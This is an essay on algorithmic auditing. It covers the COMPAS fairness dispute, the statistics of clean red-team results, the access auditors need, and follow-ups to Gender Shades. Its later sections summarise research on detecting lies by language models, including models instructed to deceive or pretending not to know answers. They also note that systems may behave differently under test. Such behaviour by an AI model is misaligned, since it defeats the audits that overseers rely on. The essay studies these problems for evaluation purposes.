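Ragnedda and Ruiu consider technical audits indispensable and would add these questions to existing assessments and purchasing rules. They expect critics to object that auditors should not make public policy. They agree, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy choice and that the auditor would only reveal who made it.

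The questions would have exposed much that ORCAA's brief left out. They could also fail in the way Power described, because an employer can write a polished paragraph under each heading and change nothing. Ragnedda and Ruiu make the more demanding proposal that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. That would give those communities some power over the decision, which a better questionnaire can't do by itself.

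### Repairing audits or relying on them less

Defenders reply that poor audits are a reason to insist on standards, independence and consequences. Goodman and Tréhu take this view themselves and point to the history of financial auditing. In mid-nineteenth-century England, company auditors had no organised profession, no uniform standards and no required training. The United States made public companies publish audited accounts only after the crash of 1929, and tightened oversight of auditors after the Enron scandal. Lawmakers can therefore strengthen a weak audit system, but they may not do so until after a disaster.

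Audits can also be independent. The Netherlands Court of Audit, a public body, examined nine government algorithms against a framework that anyone can download, and found in 2022 that six fell short. Paid auditors sometimes criticise their clients too. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, reports that nearly all of the first 19 DSA audits contained negative conclusions.

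Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup in 2021 that she most often lost work because lawyers feared that finding a problem they could not fix would cost the company its "plausible deniability". Her experience suggests that an audit can threaten a company, since companies should be eager to buy audits if audits mainly protected them. It also suggests that the companies that do hire auditors are disproportionately those that expect good results, in which case published audits would make the industry look better than it is.

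Defenders add that outsiders would know less without audits. Critics of HireVue could quote ORCAA's caveats because ORCAA had written them down. This argument is much weaker when the client keeps the report secret, as nondisclosure agreements often allow. Terzis and colleagues suggest remedies that regulators could adopt under the existing DSA, such as making auditors list the documents a platform refused to show them.

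Neither side has the evidence to settle the dispute. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses the criticism that his original work tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect being studied. Critics of AI audits do this when they cite HireVue and Facebook, as do defenders when they cite *Gender Shades*. Solarova and Pecher (2026) observe that little is known about how DSA auditors work or how effective they are.

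A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without a duty to be audited, and measure harm to people over several years instead of counting reports. To find out whether having clients pay their auditors distorts results, a regulator could assign auditors to some platforms at random and pay them from a common fund. If those auditors found many more failures than client-paid auditors did on comparable platforms, the case for reform would be strong. If harm stayed the same even with independent auditors and enforceable findings, the AI Now Institute's case for bans and limits on market power would look stronger.

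The claim that audits protect companies needs a separate test. Researchers could give regulators or judges the same complaint about a system, attach a favourable but irrelevant audit to half the copies, and see whether those who received the audit were more likely to dismiss the complaint.

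## Can a measured result settle whether a system is acceptable?

Whether an audit protects the public or the company depends partly on what people may conclude from its results. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

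ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how the newsroom's reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records. They treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending and counted any medium or high score as a flag for reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
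| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it gave low scores to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black defendants.

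Northpointe, the developer, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It objected that the reporters' statistics ignored the two groups' different reoffending rates, and it looked instead at how reliable a flag was. By the reporters' own counts, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica accepted this and stood by its finding about the errors.

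Each side was right on its own measure. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their data. This inflated the reoffending rates and made flags look more reliable than they were. It did not affect the 45% and 23% figures, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

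Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that better engineering of the usual kind would not have ended the dispute. The proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- the base rate, *p*: the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, PPV: the share of flagged people who reoffend, which was the developer's measure;
- the false negative rate, FNR: the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag;
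- the false positive rate, FPR: the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway, which was the reporters' main concern.

One equation connects them:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false flags for each correct one, gives the share of the group that it flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the share of people who do not reoffend that the tool flags wrongly.

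Suppose a tool flags people it predicts will reoffend in two groups of 100, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second do reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Other people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
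| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |

The tool wrongly flags people who do not reoffend four times as often in group A as in group B, although 60% of its flags are correct in both groups. A court could order the vendor to lower group A's false positive rate to 10%, matching group B's. If 60% of flags still had to be correct, the tool would miss 85% of group A's reoffenders. The vendor could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, but if the tool still caught the same 12 reoffenders in that group, only 27% of its flags there would be correct.

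The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the tool never flags a harmless person. Neither was true in Broward County, where the base rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

Each standard addresses a real complaint. A defendant who would not have reoffended can object to facing a higher risk of a false flag than a similar person in another group. But if flags were less reliable for one group, a judge who treated all flags alike would be detaining that group's members on weaker evidence. An auditor can measure both problems precisely and still have no way to choose between the standards. The measurements also depend on both sides' assumption that a new arrest indicates a new crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates and the figures for flag reliability are both wrong.

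A more accurate tool would make the choice less painful. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) treat unfairness as a matter of degree. They consider scores that are right on average for the whole population, so that 30% of the people with a 30% risk score reoffend. For these scores, they take a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness: differences in what a score means for each group, and differences in the scores that each group's reoffenders and non-reoffenders receive. The sum equals the tool's mean squared error times a measure of how much the groups' shares of reoffenders differ from their shares of non-reoffenders. A better model that halved the error would therefore halve the sum.

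In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on standard datasets, many techniques for making models fairer mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for the other. Techniques that reduced accuracy tended to increase total unfairness. But the total is a net figure, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, and Elzayn and Goldin don't claim this would be ethically acceptable.

Defendants may also change their behaviour in response to the tool. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that the two standards can then both be met, even when the groups' circumstances differ substantially. Chouldechova's equation still applies, so a tool that makes some false flags can meet both only if the groups end up reoffending at the same rate. A court would need evidence that its own defendants respond this way.

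Adding more criteria to an audit does not remove the need to decide which differences between groups matter. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a system can satisfy any finite checklist of fairness criteria and still violate another one if the two groups' data differ at all, even when their base rates are equal. A well-chosen checklist does limit how large the remaining difference can be, and the limit tightens as the list grows. The theorem guarantees only that some difference remains, and it might be one that nobody has reason to mind.

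### Systems that pass and should not exist

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute argued about how a risk score should treat people, but some systems would be wrong however evenly they treated people. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a research paper, describes an algorithm that searches social media data for people over 60 with few friends. Drones collect them, and a company turns them into food. The company invites researchers to make the system ethical, and they apply the three usual tests of fairness, accountability and transparency.

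In the fairness audit, the algorithm selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. After the engineers add data from 3,000 more people, the rates for all groups are between 41.2% and 56.9%. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. For transparency, it lists the variables behind its decision. The company also promises not to sue outside auditors, a protection many real auditors lack.

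The correction left the selection rate for those white men unchanged and raised it for every other group, so the audit made the system fairer by getting more people killed. The system would still fail a stricter audit that applied the four-fifths rule to the shares of people spared, but the engineers could fix that with another round of data.

Defenders of auditing can rightly reply that any sensible set of criteria would include a rule against killing people, but measuring the algorithm more carefully would not produce that rule. The researchers in the satire test the system thoroughly and never question its purpose, because their client has already decided it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions to make developers consider earlier, and in writing, whether the predictive task is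 legitimate and whether the data suit it.

In practice, collecting more data to even out a system's errors can wrong people. Raji and colleagues give the example of IBM's Diversity in Faces, a facial recognition dataset built from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be included. Raji and colleagues add that such breaches of privacy often do the most harm to the marginalised groups that a more varied dataset is supposed to help.

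More accurate facial recognition can make an unjust use of it more effective. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, worked out who he was, and arrested him a week after his journey. Glukhin said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

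The police identified the right man, so an accuracy audit would have counted the identification as a success. Equal error rates for every skin type would not have helped him. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and warned that using the technology in this way could deter other people from protesting.

The court left room for police to use facial recognition under detailed rules with adequate safeguards, as Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia*. The same cameras, with the same error rates, might be acceptable for finding a missing child. Chouldechova makes a similar point about risk scores. A high score is a burden when it leads to a longer sentence, but it may be a benefit at some agencies, which use scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. An auditor who knows only how the software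 performs can't tell how it is being used, and so can't tell whether its errors hurt people or help them.

### Who could supply the criteria

A legislature is the obvious source of criteria because voters can hold it responsible for them. In 2021 Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination by insurers, including through algorithms. The state's insurance regulator then drafted tests for life insurance, which would compare how often similar applicants of different races were refused and what prices they paid. The tests needed a definition of "similar", and the regulator proposed one based on the type of policy, the size of the payout, and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. An insurer with a substantial and statistically significant racial gap that these factors did not explain would have to investigate further.

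Staff of ORCAA, which helped Colorado with the law, wrote *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They use mortgages to show how much an audit's result depends on the choice of factors. US lenders rely on credit scores, which have long counted mortgage payments but began to count rent payments only in 2014, and only in some versions. This favours homeowners, and decades of racist lending helped determine who owns a home. If an auditor treats the credit score as a legitimate factor, part of the racial gap in mortgage refusals disappears from the results, although the lender has not changed its decisions. ORCAA calls this choice "a question of ethics and policy, not a math problem".

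Legislation gives auditors an authoritative criterion, but the law may be unjust. A court applying Russian law fined Glukhin. An audit of whether the Moscow police had followed that law would have needed a further standard to judge whether their actions were acceptable, such as the human rights convention that the judges in Strasbourg applied.

Another possibility is to ask the people a system affects. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the mulching proposal, mocks a careless version of this. Its target is efforts to fit language models to the values of different communities. In the sequel, the company surveys 32 communities and counts itself successful when it kills immigrants, dissidents and other groups at the rates each community prefers. One satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." The company discards complaints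 and replaces them with computer-generated survey answers.

Surveying a community about how to configure a system carries two risks. The majority may not be the people the system harms, and the survey may leave out the option of not having the system. These risks are stronger reasons to take more care over who gets asked and what they can refuse than to leave the choice to the developer.

The ethical matrix is a more careful way of consulting people. Ben Mepham devised it to help people judge new food and farming technologies. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020) describes the original layout, with a row for each group with a stake in the technology and a column for each principle, such as wellbeing, autonomy or justice. ORCAA uses concerns as the columns instead of principles. It asks representatives of each group how the system could fail or benefit them, then colours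 each cell. Red marks a possible grave harm or a breach of a firm constraint such as a law, yellow marks a lesser worry, and green marks no worry.

One of ORCAA's examples is a payments company whose algorithm blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account:

| | Algorithm blocks an honest payment | Algorithm misses a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major problem | Indifferent |
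| Payments company | Moderate worry about lost business | Harmed |

The matrix shows that blocking payments more readily protects the company but harms its customers. But filling it in doesn't establish how many frozen accounts are acceptable for each fraud stopped, which ORCAA leaves to discussion.

The result also depends on which groups have a row in the matrix. ORCAA sketched a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave harmful diet advice. The rows cover visitors to the website, visitors with eating disorders, the association, the chatbot's developer, and practitioners who treat eating disorders. There is no separate row for the five paid helpline staff the association had laid off when it turned to Tessa.

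Choosing the columns is just as important. *ECHO* (2025) describes versions of the matrix for AI whose columns list faults such as unrepresentative data or a poor proxy for what the developer wants to predict. The Moscow cameras might have no red cells in such a matrix, but they would get one if a column for freedom of expression were added.

### Can auditors leave the judgement to others?

Auditors can say that a system is acceptable *if* a particular standard is right, show the trade-offs each standard would involve, and let others choose. Mökander and colleagues similarly think auditors should mainly prompt an organisation to deliberate. They hope this will lead to decisions that, even if imperfect, are "at least publicly defensible".

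A conditional report on COMPAS might say that the software comes close to passing if flags must be equally reliable for both groups. If harmless defendants must run the same risk of a false flag, it fails by 21 percentage points. Chouldechova shows how to translate such a gap into punishment. Under a simple policy in which every flagged defendant gets a long sentence and everyone else a short one, the average difference between harmless black and harmless white defendants is

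(long sentence − short sentence) × difference in false positive rates

With sentences of 13 months and one month, this comes to 12 × 0.214, or about 2.6 extra months for black defendants who would not have reoffended. Real judges don't sentence so mechanically, but a legislator with no training in statistics can debate whether 2.6 extra months is acceptable.

The reply works well for COMPAS because both standards were already public and had competent advocates. It is harder to apply when the measurements themselves depend on value judgements. For instance, the reporters counted medium scores as flags and found that black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to receive a false flag. When they counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) points out that analysts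 make value judgements when they decide how to measure what the decision-maker wants, and again when they estimate what a decision is worth to the people it affects. An honest conditional report would therefore need a long list of conditions, and the auditor would have to decide which ones deserve a reader's attention.

The conditions may also get lost, as ORCAA's caveats did in HireVue's press release. And a conditional claim can be true but useless. The mulching researchers could correctly report that their system is acceptable if equal selection rates are all that matters. To be useful, the report would have to include the condition on which everything else depends, that the company may kill people for food. For the Moscow cameras, the condition would be that police may track down peaceful protesters. An auditor could write that sentence without data or access to the software, and readers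 would learn more from it than from the error rates. But an auditor paid by the police might be reluctant to write it.

Measurement alone can occasionally decide between two systems. Suppose a rival to COMPAS made fewer errors of both kinds in each group, its flags were more reliable, and the gaps between groups were smaller on all these measures. Neither side of the 2016 dispute would have a reason to prefer COMPAS, and an auditor could recommend replacing it without choosing between their standards. The rival might still be unacceptable, because some people think courts should not detain anyone based on a prediction.

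Someone with the authority to do so has to decide whether a system is acceptable. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) argues that the trouble with COMPAS was less that it was unfair than that it imposed one view of fairness without discussion or justification. To use such a tool legitimately, officials would have to actively seek criticisms of it, try to convince the people concerned that their decisions made sense, and be prepared to change those decisions. In Broward County, this could mean publishing both sets of error rates, hearing from defendants and victims of crime, and then choosing a standard and explaining why.

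The county could do all of this and still choose a bad standard, since people can agree to an injustice even after a long and open discussion. But a defendant who thought the standard was wrong would know who chose it and which reasons to challenge.

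## How much does a clean result show?

An auditor who checks a system against a chosen standard may find no breaches. The system may meet the standard, or the auditor may have tried too few cases or the wrong ones. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audits of medical risk models, points out that the printed result looks the same either way.

### A thousand trials without a failure

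Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 independent questions to a medical chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1,000. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. For *n* trials without a failure, the general rule is

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, because 5% is one in twenty. A failure rate above 0.3% would have produced at least one dangerous answer in more than 95% of such tests, so the auditor can rule out a rate that high with reasonable confidence. But if people use the chatbot ten million times, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 dangerous answers, and the test result is consistent with both that number and zero.

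Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

Showing that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails no more than once in a billion. Developers usually test language models with hundreds or thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), while people send the models billions a day.

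Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a test would miss a real problem completely. The first two columns match the sizes of actual safety tests for language models:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
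| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If the model instead fails on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Tests of this size are therefore good at ruling out common failures but almost useless for rare ones, which may include the most catastrophic.

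The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, Kaur estimates that 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from roughly 0.6% to 2%.

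The same clean record can also support very different claims, depending on how people will use the system. Developers sometimes check whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, by testing each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task and an agent that failed all ten attempts at each step. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that the risk of it completing the task is below 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot show.

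### Gaps too small and groups too small

Auditors need far more data to compare two groups than most people would guess. Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of one group and 27% of another. By the usual conventions, an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

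where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. Here it comes to 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,550 people per group. An auditor with 500 people in each group would detect the gap less than one time in five. The interview tool's larger gap, between 30% and 21%, would take about 360 people per group, still more than the 200 and 100 who applied.

The sample an audit needs quickly becomes impractically large when groups intersect. Two sexes, four races and three age bands make 24 groups, so finding three-point gaps between them would take about 85,000 applicants even if they were spread evenly. In a very small group, no result can be conclusive. If a tool passes 30% of applicants overall and rejects all eight members of one group, chance alone would produce that result in about one such group in 17, which is too often to meet the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance.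 *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how this limit varies with group size and selection rate.

New York City's rules for bias audits of hiring tools let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This has a reasonable statistical basis, but *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the omitted groups may be the ones most exposed to bias. An audit that leaves out Native American applicants doesn't show how the tool treats them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such groups as unresolved. In its experiments, a method for finding disparities detected a planted gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, and in about 95% when it had 120.

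A good overall result can hide gaps even in a large dataset. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women's impact ratio for shortlisting for mid-salary jobs was 0.786. Across all jobs, non-binary candidates reached shortlists at less than a third of the rate for men (a ratio of 0.295), though this figure rests on only 285 records. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, and an auditor can't calculate a selection rate for people who never enter the process.

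The Barcelona data did not include candidates' skills or experience, so these gaps do not prove discrimination, but they are a reason for auditors to look beyond the overall figure.

Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a tool passes 30% of 1,000 men and 29% of 1,000 women, and the law forbids a gap of more than three points. The tool easily passes the audit if the auditor presumes that it complies, because the data give no reason to think otherwise. But it fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, because the data are also compatible with a true gap of just over four points.

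If an auditor presumes compliance, the employer has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample is rarely enough to prove a violation. New York's rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify whether the auditor should presume compliance. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can only reject the starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant confirmation that it is.

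### Test cases and real cases

Even a large, independent set of trials is evidence only about cases like those in the set. The medical chatbot might answer 1,000 well-written questions safely but give dangerous advice to frightened patients who leave out half their symptoms. The upper bound of 0.3%, though correct for the test questions, would not apply to those patients.

Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because most real users are not trying to cause harm, the comparison does not show whether the collections resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

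An auditor can also check the wrong data without realising it. Roy and colleagues tested a method for diagnosing what causes a gap between patient groups, using artificial data in which they knew the cause. The method classified all 144 cases correctly when they specified the columns that stood in for group membership. When they specified the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and gave no warning of the error.

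A system or a company may also behave differently during a test than it does the rest of the time.

### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that sending more queries can't fully solve these problems because, without further assumptions, no finite number of black-box queries can guarantee how a system will behave. Auditors with white-box access can use a model's gradients to calculate which changes to an input will make the model more likely to fail. They can also alter its internal values directly, which may expose faults that ordinary inputs rarely trigger.

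White-box access may even provide positive evidence that a fault is absent. An auditor with black-box access can test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics only by trying examples. With white-box access, the auditor might also find that the chatbot's internal states contain no trace of whether a user is liberal or conservative, which would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

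Cen and Alur look for the least access that makes an audit worthwhile. Models built from the same training data and design can behave differently, so an auditor who sees only the data and design can't tell how the finished model behaves. They conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. They doubt that an auditor needs to see inside the model to calculate a measure such as the impact ratio. An auditor may need more access to answer other questions, such as whether a developer has removed someone's data from a model.

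The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions make them sound, but neither measured how far more data can make up for less access. Cen later worked on a study that did. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each network received, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which served as their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks:

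| Task | Models audited | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors; deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | With predictions alone, a score of about 0.50; the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, its last internal layer 0.06 and its first 0.05 |
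| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers; 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer; 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

Each score for the last two tasks is the chance that the auditor ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect auditor would score 1.

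More data can replace deeper access when outputs alone are enough to answer the auditor's question. A bias audit of a hiring tool, for example, usually measures the difference between two groups' average outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate both averages.

When the developer might be faking predictions, extra queries did not help an auditor who saw only predictions. The fake ones were plausible on their own, and the auditor would have needed the model's internal values to detect that they belonged to a different input. A black-box audit of a hiring tool can therefore be no more reliable than the auditor's reasons for believing that the predictions come from the tool employers actually use.

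Lie detection fell between these two cases. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17 for auditors without access to internal layers and by about 0.06 for those with it. Access to one internal layer gave nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one of the four models, Mistral, enough data did make up for the missing layers, so a rule about access based on one model could be wrong for another.

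The lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues trained them on models that had been told to deceive. With the most data and full access, the detectors scored an average of 0.99 on new examples of that kind, but 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know an answer. More training data often made this worse. A clean result from one of these detectors would be little evidence about kinds of lies missing from the detector's training data.

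The first two tasks used small artificial models, and a cleverer auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The results support the broader access that Casper and colleagues call for when an auditor is looking for deception, and the more modest minimum that Cen and Alur propose when the auditor is measuring selection rates. Regulators could reasonably require different access for these two kinds of audit.

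### Sound parts and unsound systems

People seldom use a model on its own. A hiring product might combine a program that extracts dates from résumés with a model that scores the results. Suppose the program leaves a field blank when it can't read a date, and the model treats a blank field as no experience. Each part does what its designers specified, but together they reject experienced applicants who write dates in an unfamiliar format. An auditor who tested both parts thoroughly but separately could miss the fault.

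*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares this danger to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Aviation regulators already required audits of how an aircraft's systems work together, so even established rules do not always prevent such failures.

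Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that examine how the parts of an AI system fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. These 58 documents described more than 28 approaches, but 65.5% of the documents only outlined or proposed an approach instead of applying an existing method. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. When a company had built a product on another company's general-purpose model, auditors usually examined the model and the product separately.

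The search ended in November 2024, so it missed newer work such as the 2026 tests of whole teams of agents. Even those tests would not detect effects across different organisations' systems.

Testing the whole product can still miss how its developers made it. In *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, Marsh describes workers in Kenya who earned between $1.30 and $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual material so that AI models could learn to avoid it. An auditor who tested only a chatbot's answers might find no such material in them and never learn about these workers.

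### When a clean result expires

In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Anyone still relying on the 2017 figure in 2022 would have judged the agency much too harshly, but a gap can also widen after a clean audit. Galdón-Clavell notes that the applicants, the job market, the staff's habits and the software can all change between audits.

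New York City requires a bias audit every year, while the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. A yearly audit could be out of date within a week if the vendor replaces the model. A rule triggered only by modifications would not require a new assessment when the mix of applicants changes.

Continuous monitoring would cover both, but repeated testing raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tested a perfectly fair tool every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Auditors can set a stricter threshold to correct for this, but that makes real problems harder to detect. Roy and colleagues also found that an alarm threshold tuned on one simulated group of patients did not work reliably on another.

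### Making a clean result more convincing

The best way to strengthen a clean result is to show that the audit would have found a problem if there had been one. An auditor can do this by running the same tests on a model known to have the problem. METR's reviewers lacked this confidence in Anthropic's methods, which they said might not have detected a higher risk.

Kaur illustrates the value of such a check with a hypothetical team of expert testers that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team gets nothing harmful from a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 times rather than once in 1,000. Both percentages matter, because a team that also got harmful output from 90% of acceptable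 models would learn nothing from a clean result. Kaur says developers often build faulty models for comparison but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

Auditors can also measure how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each test query, even if it doesn't give one during the test, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes. They can then estimate the risk across a much larger number of queries from how the highest of these probabilities rise as the test grows. The estimates depend on which queries the auditor starts with, so they can't make up for badly chosen ones.

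For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors instead examine which features the system uses, how these relate to group membership, and what the organisation does in practice. For instance, if a hiring tool penalises gaps in employment, an auditor can see the risk to people who have had long illnesses without waiting for hundreds of them to apply.

Much of the remaining improvement would take almost no extra work, because auditors would only be reporting what they already know. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found just one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. The medical chatbot's auditor could usefully report that version 3 gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 independent questions, drawn at random from last month's real conversations, and that the failure rate is therefore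 probably below 0.3%. The auditor could add that there were too few questions about children to reach a conclusion, and that the result no longer applies once the developer changes the model. A hospital that expects 20,000 similar conversations a year could work out that the result is consistent with as many as 60 dangerous answers a year, and decide whether to accept that risk.

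## Do audits change what organisations do?

The best evidence that an audit can make companies fix their products comes from a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of systems that labelled faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested all three companies in August 2018 with the same photographs, and also tested Amazon and Kairos.

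| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap in error rates between best-served and worst-served groups, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points | 8.7% |

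Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Amazon still mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women but none of the lighter-skinned men.

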